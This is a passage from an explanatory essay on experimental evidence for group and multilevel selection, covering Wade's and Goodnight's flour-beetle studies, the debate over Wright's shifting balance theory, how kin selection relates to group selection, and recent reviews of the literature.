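| Intact community | Different in both species | Different in both species |
| Each species alone | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| One selected species with an unselected strain of the other | No significant difference | Different in both species |

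Selection for many *T. castaneum* produced high numbers only when the selected strain lived with the *T. confusum* strain that had been through the same selection. If selection had simply produced females that lay more eggs, the *T. castaneum* strain should also have done well alone, or at least with an unselected competitor, but it did not. For population size, then, the communities had inherited a fit between the two strains.

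In emigration, by contrast, the selected beetles differed only when a competitor was present, but any strain of the competitor was enough. Selection therefore seems to have changed how the selected species reacts to the other, and the genes for that reaction can be in one species.

With only two replicates per treatment, the tests could have missed a small difference in population size. But the same lines differed clearly when the communities were intact, and the third test was sensitive enough to detect the differences in emigration. Any difference in population size that the tests missed would have to be considerably smaller than the one seen in the intact communities.

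Goodnight concludes that individual selection cannot act on an interaction between species, and that selection between communities can therefore use genetic variance that selection at lower levels cannot. The first claim needs qualifying, because ordinary selection can make a gene in *T. castaneum* more common if it does well beside the *T. confusum* in its own jar. But a beetle cannot pass on the other species' genes to its offspring, so individual selection cannot favour the pair as a pair. Selection between communities can, because both strains from a chosen community go into the new jar together.

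Wade's original populations contained only one species, so nobody could separate them in this way. Extending the result to them relies on an analogy, but a reasonable one, because flour beetles eat and crowd members of their own species much as they do members of the other species.

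## What the results say about selection in nature

Biologists who accept Wade's figures still disagree about whether selection between populations has shaped animals outside the laboratory.

Wade's experiments used small founding groups, complete isolation and selection in every generation. Critics had called this combination rare in nature, and the experiments can't show otherwise because Wade created it himself.

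Wade and the philosopher James Griesemer answered this worry in 1988 by comparing the case for group selection with Darwin's case for natural selection. Darwin knew from breeders that selection can change animals. He also knew that wild animals vary, pass on some of their differences and mostly die before they breed. He inferred that selection works in nature too, although he had not watched it produce a new species.

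According to Griesemer and Wade, experimenters learn about causes in the laboratory by acting as causes themselves. Wade chose which jars would found new populations, so he knows that this choice made the high populations differ from the controls. Field biologists usually can't intervene like this, but they can observe the traits of wild populations and the conditions they live in. Biologists have to combine the two kinds of knowledge to argue that selection between populations produced a pattern in the wild.

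This is a sensible account of what the jar experiments can establish, but much work remains to be done in the field. Darwin could point to variation and early death in almost any species. To assess selection between populations, a biologist needs to know how many animals start a wild population, whether they come from one place or several, how many migrants arrive later and how often populations die out. Small differences in these numbers matter, as the earlier calculation for migration showed.

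David Sloan Wilson says in the Prosocial World essays that anyone who finds the conditions artificial should run another experiment under different ones. Biologists have run several, with mixed results. The killifish did not respond to selection on population size, and the parasitic worms responded in one experiment out of three. In *Three Perspectives on Multilevel Selection*, Dimond (2014) selected groups of five female parasitic wasps for the number of offspring they produced per host. The number did not rise, although the sex ratio changed. Dimond adds that under some definitions of a group, the experiment did not involve selection between groups.

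### Wright's theory and a second beetle experiment

In the 1930s, the American geneticist Sewall Wright proposed a form of selection between populations in which none has to die out and the successful ones send out more migrants. It was part of his shifting balance theory, his attempt to explain how a species can acquire genes that are useful only in combination.

Suppose each animal carries one copy of each of two genes, and nearly all animals are type *ab*, with a fitness of 1. Type *AB* would do better, at 1.1, but the mixed types *Ab* and *aB* do worse, at 0.9. A new *A* almost always occurs with *b*, so selection removes it, and the same happens to a new *B*. Wright pictured such a species as stuck on a low peak, with a valley between it and a higher one.

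*A Critique of Sewall Wright's Shifting Balance Theory of Evolution* (Coyne, Barton and Turelli, 1997) describes Wright's solution in three phases. First, drift in a small population makes *A* and *B* more common by chance, against selection. Second, selection within that population starts to favour them. In the example, it favours *A* once more than a third of the animals carry *B*, and *B* once more than a third carry *A*. Third, the population of *AB* animals sends out more migrants than its neighbours do, and the combination spreads through the species.

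Wade and Goodnight (1991), in *Wright's shifting balance theory*, imitated this kind of migration with *Tribolium castaneum*. They measured a population's productivity as the number of adult offspring that 20 breeding adults produced in 60 days. They took beetles from populations above the average, in proportion to each one's surplus, and pooled them. They then distributed the pooled beetles among populations below the average, in proportion to each one's shortfall. For example, if four populations had produced 160, 120, 80 and 40 adults, the first would have supplied 15 of every 20 migrants and the second five. The fourth would have received 15 of those migrants and the third five.

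Wade and Goodnight moved beetles in this way every generation in one treatment, every second generation in another and every third in the last. Each treatment had controls that exchanged as many migrants, but regardless of productivity. Productivity rose substantially above the controls in all three treatments. The response was largest, relative to the strength of selection, when they selected every second generation. They took this as a sign that productivity depended on interactions among genes, and presented the experiment as confirming Wright's theory.

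The experiment resolves part of the worry about artificial conditions, because the populations responded to selection even though migrants from different populations mixed in a pool and no population had to die out.

Coyne and colleagues accepted that productivity had risen but denied that this confirmed Wright's claim that a species divided into small populations can adapt better than one large population under ordinary selection. Wade and Goodnight had no large population for comparison. Coyne and colleagues suggested creating one by having every population contribute beetles, in proportion to its productivity, to a single, randomly mating pool. The experimenters would then divide the mated adults arbitrarily into new groups.

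They also argued that the procedure would have worked on a trait controlled by one additive gene, with no valley to cross. Breeders have long selected whole families in a similar way when a trait has low heritability. The strong response to selection every second generation doesn't establish that genes interact, because each treatment had only one line and chance could have produced the difference between treatments. Even a repeatable difference would not prove interaction, since the response to intermittent selection can also be the largest in single-gene models.

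Their main objection to the theory itself concerned the last phase, and the example with two genes shows the difficulty. An *AB* migrant that arrives among *ab* residents will almost certainly mate with one of them. If the genes separate freely, a quarter of the offspring will have the good combination *AB*, a quarter will be *ab* and half will be mixed. Their average fitness is 0.975, which is lower than that of the residents. The good combination can therefore spread only if enough migrants arrive to push both genes past the same threshold of one third.

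Wade and Goodnight replied in 1998 with evidence for the separate parts of Wright's shifting balance theory: species are divided into local populations, genes interact, and groups respond to selection in the laboratory and undergo it in the field. Coyne, Barton and Turelli answered in *Is Wright's Shifting Balance Process Important in Evolution?* (2000) that evidence for each part does not show that the parts ever occur together in the required order.

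They also considered most of the experiments on groups irrelevant to Wright's theory, which mainly concerned genes that work well together inside one animal. One of Wade and Goodnight's field cases involved nematodes that parasitize fig wasps. The nematodes do less harm when they pass from a wasp to its own offspring than when they spread between unrelated wasps. This may well result from selection between groups of nematodes, but the less harmful ones can spread without drift.

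This is a good objection to Wright's theory, but Wade's original result doesn't depend on drift carrying a population across a fitness valley. Selection between populations could be common in nature even if Wright's three phases almost never occur in sequence.

The critics appear to have won the argument over Wright's theory, although Goodnight and Wade replied again in *The Ongoing Synthesis* (2000). The geneticist James Crow had welcomed the 1991 experiment as confirmation, but Coyne writes in *Teaching Evolution* that the critique led Crow to stop accepting the theory. O'Fallon and Adler (2006) knew of no uncontested observation of the process in nature. The closest case in the 1997 critique was a bacterium that spreads through Californian fruit flies once about 15% of a local population carries it, and that makes the flies about 2% less fit.

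### Kin selection as another description

The founders of each of Wade's populations came from one jar, so they were relatives, and they became more closely related as the rounds went by. Kin selection may therefore describe the same process. In this theory, due to William Hamilton, an animal can spread its genes by helping relatives that carry copies of them. Helping spreads if

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to others and *r* is their relatedness.

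The same rule follows from counting groups. Suppose that helpers breed true, that helping costs an animal *c*, and that every animal gains *b* times the share of helpers in its group. Let *V* be the variance in helping across the whole species and *r* the share of it that lies between groups. If average fitness is 1, the change in the frequency of helpers in one generation has two parts:

- within groups: −*c*(1 − *r*)*V*
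- between groups: (*b* − *c*)*rV*

Helpers leave fewer offspring than other members of their group, but groups with more helpers leave more offspring. These two effects add up to (*rb* − *c*)*V*, which is positive exactly when Hamilton's rule holds. Goodnight interprets *r* as the share of variance among groups and points out that processes other than kinship can increase it.

Given the shares for 16 founders in the earlier table, helping would spread after one generation only if its benefit were more than 16 times the helper's loss. After nine generations, a benefit more than 2.5 times the loss would be enough.

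In cases like this, choosing between the two accounts is a matter of convenience. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, says they describe the same evolutionary process from different perspectives. Van Veelen (2020), in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, disagrees, arguing that some group selection is not kin selection and that Hamilton's rule sometimes predicts the wrong direction of selection.

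The trouble comes when effects do not simply add up. Suppose that animals live in groups of four and that helping costs 1. Each member gains 8 if all four help, and nobody gains anything otherwise. Consider two species in which half of the animals are helpers:

| | Species 1 | Species 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Half have one helper, half have three | One eighth have four helpers, one eighth have none, the rest have two |
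| Share of variance between groups (*r*) | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Average gain to a helper | 0 | 2 |
| Cost of helping | 1 | 1 |
| Result | Helping declines | Helping spreads |

No fixed values of *b* and *c* make the rule correct for both species. Its supporters can make it hold by using regression to estimate *b* and *c* separately in each species. But those estimates depend on how the helpers are grouped, so they can't be applied to another species or even to a later generation. This matters for the beetles because Goodnight's experiments with two-species communities suggest that interactions of this kind contributed to the response.

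In the quail experiment by Muir and colleagues, groups of relatives gained ten times as much weight as random groups. All 16 birds in each kin cage had the same father, and no two birds in a random cage did, which shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations in practice.

Muir and colleagues ranked each bird by its relatives' performance as well as its own. When relatives shared a cage, the ranking therefore gave weight to the performance of the whole cage. Housing relatives together thus increased both relatedness within groups and selection between them. Supporters of kin selection can attribute the results to the increased relatedness, while supporters of group selection can attribute them to the stronger selection between groups.

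The genetic estimates do explain why the company mattered so much. The variance in the birds' genetic effects on their own weight was 24.6. For the effect on each cage mate it was only 1.04, but every bird had 15 cage mates. The covariance between the two effects was −1.2, so the variance of a bird's total genetic effect on the weight of its cage was

24.6 + 2 × 15 × (−1.2) + 15² × 1.04 = 222.6

or about nine times the variance of its effect on itself. Selecting birds by their own weight misses most of this. Muir and colleagues suggest that suitable conditions may be common in nature, because giving the group only a fifth of the weight in selection would produce nearly the best possible response. That makes the requirement less demanding, but somebody still has to find out how often wild groups meet it.

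### Why the experiments persuaded so few biologists

Wilson complains that the laboratory evidence had "virtually no impact" on what most evolutionary biologists thought. He organised a symposium in 1997 where Goodnight reviewed the experiments and Maynard Smith also spoke. Goodnight expected the talk to be a turning point but was disappointed.

The published version of the talk, *Experimental studies of group selection* by Goodnight and Lori Stevens, gives a partial explanation. Goodnight and Stevens argued that the two camps ask different questions. Biologists who take the approach they called adaptationist start from an existing trait, such as altruism, and ask how it arose. Many follow Williams's rule of preferring individual-level explanations, so they accept only traits that harm the individual as evidence for group selection. Biologists who take the genetical approach ask how selection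 changes traits now, altruistic or not.

Females in Wade's high populations, for example, laid more eggs than control females. On the genetical approach, this difference shows that selection between populations raised fecundity. An adaptationist who found equally fertile females in the wild would point out that laying many eggs also benefits the individual and would see no need to mention populations, but this conclusion is compatible with the genetical one.

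This helps explain why sceptics could ignore the experiments without disputing the results. But they have also disputed some results, including those of Wilson's favourite experiment, in which Muir selected hens for egg production. According to Wilson, breeding from the best layer in each cage lowered production, because the best layers were bullies, while breeding from the best cages raised it by 160% in six generations. The hens in each cage were sisters under both methods, so he argues that kinship cannot explain the difference.

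Coyne and colleagues gave a different account in 2000, writing that Muir had selected only whole cages and compared them with an unselected line of hens that lived alone. Aggression in the shared cages had at first reduced laying far below that of the solitary hens, and selection brought it back almost to their level. This account is compatible with a large percentage gain, because laying started so low. But if nobody selected individual hens, Wilson's reply about kinship has no basis. Muir and colleagues later wrote that they had compared both methods, starting from the same stock, and that selecting individuals had made survival worse. The two accounts conflict, so the hen experiment is a poor choice as the decisive case.

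A survey of textbooks supports Wilson's complaint about neglect. In *Multilevel Selection in the Margins*, Greene, McPeek and colleagues (2025) examined nine textbooks commonly used in undergraduate courses on evolution and animal behaviour. All nine mentioned group selection, but mostly to dismiss it, and about two thirds of the passages on the controversy gave group selection no support. Greene and colleagues work on the subject and want students to learn more about it.

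Outright rejection is less common among theorists. Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, reviewed 94 studies, most of them about models. Of the 68 that discussed whether group selection and kin selection are equivalent, 12 said they are, three said they are not, and 53 took a qualified position. Martins and Nomura also found the division between Goodnight and Stevens's two approaches less sharp than it sounds. They assigned 60 of the studies mainly to one approach or the other, but the remaining 34 combined them or fitted neither. One person classified all the studies, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain.

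The evidence has also grown. Marín, Clark and colleagues, including Wade, counted 280 supporting studies, 180 from the laboratory and 100 from the field, in *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review* (2025). They counted a study as support if it measured selection at more than one level, even if selection between individuals was stronger. They left out studies that called group selection only a possible explanation, and they expect journals to publish positive results more readily. The total therefore can't show how often selection between groups prevails in nature.

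The field studies that measure both levels are more informative. Many use a regression that estimates how an animal's survival or breeding depends on its own trait and separately on the character of its group. Marín and colleagues obtained estimates from 19 such studies. Selection between groups was stronger in some and selection between individuals in others, and the two could act in the same or opposite directions. Coyne and colleagues had warned in 2000 that researchers using this method can mistake an environmental effect for group selection, for instance when some groups are more crowded because of where they live.

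*Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild* (Philson and colleagues, 2025) found that selection on sociability in wild adult female marmots acted in opposite directions at the individual and group levels. More sociable females did better, but so did females in less sociable groups. Sociability has a heritability of only about 0.11 in these marmots, so even strong selection at either level would change it slowly.
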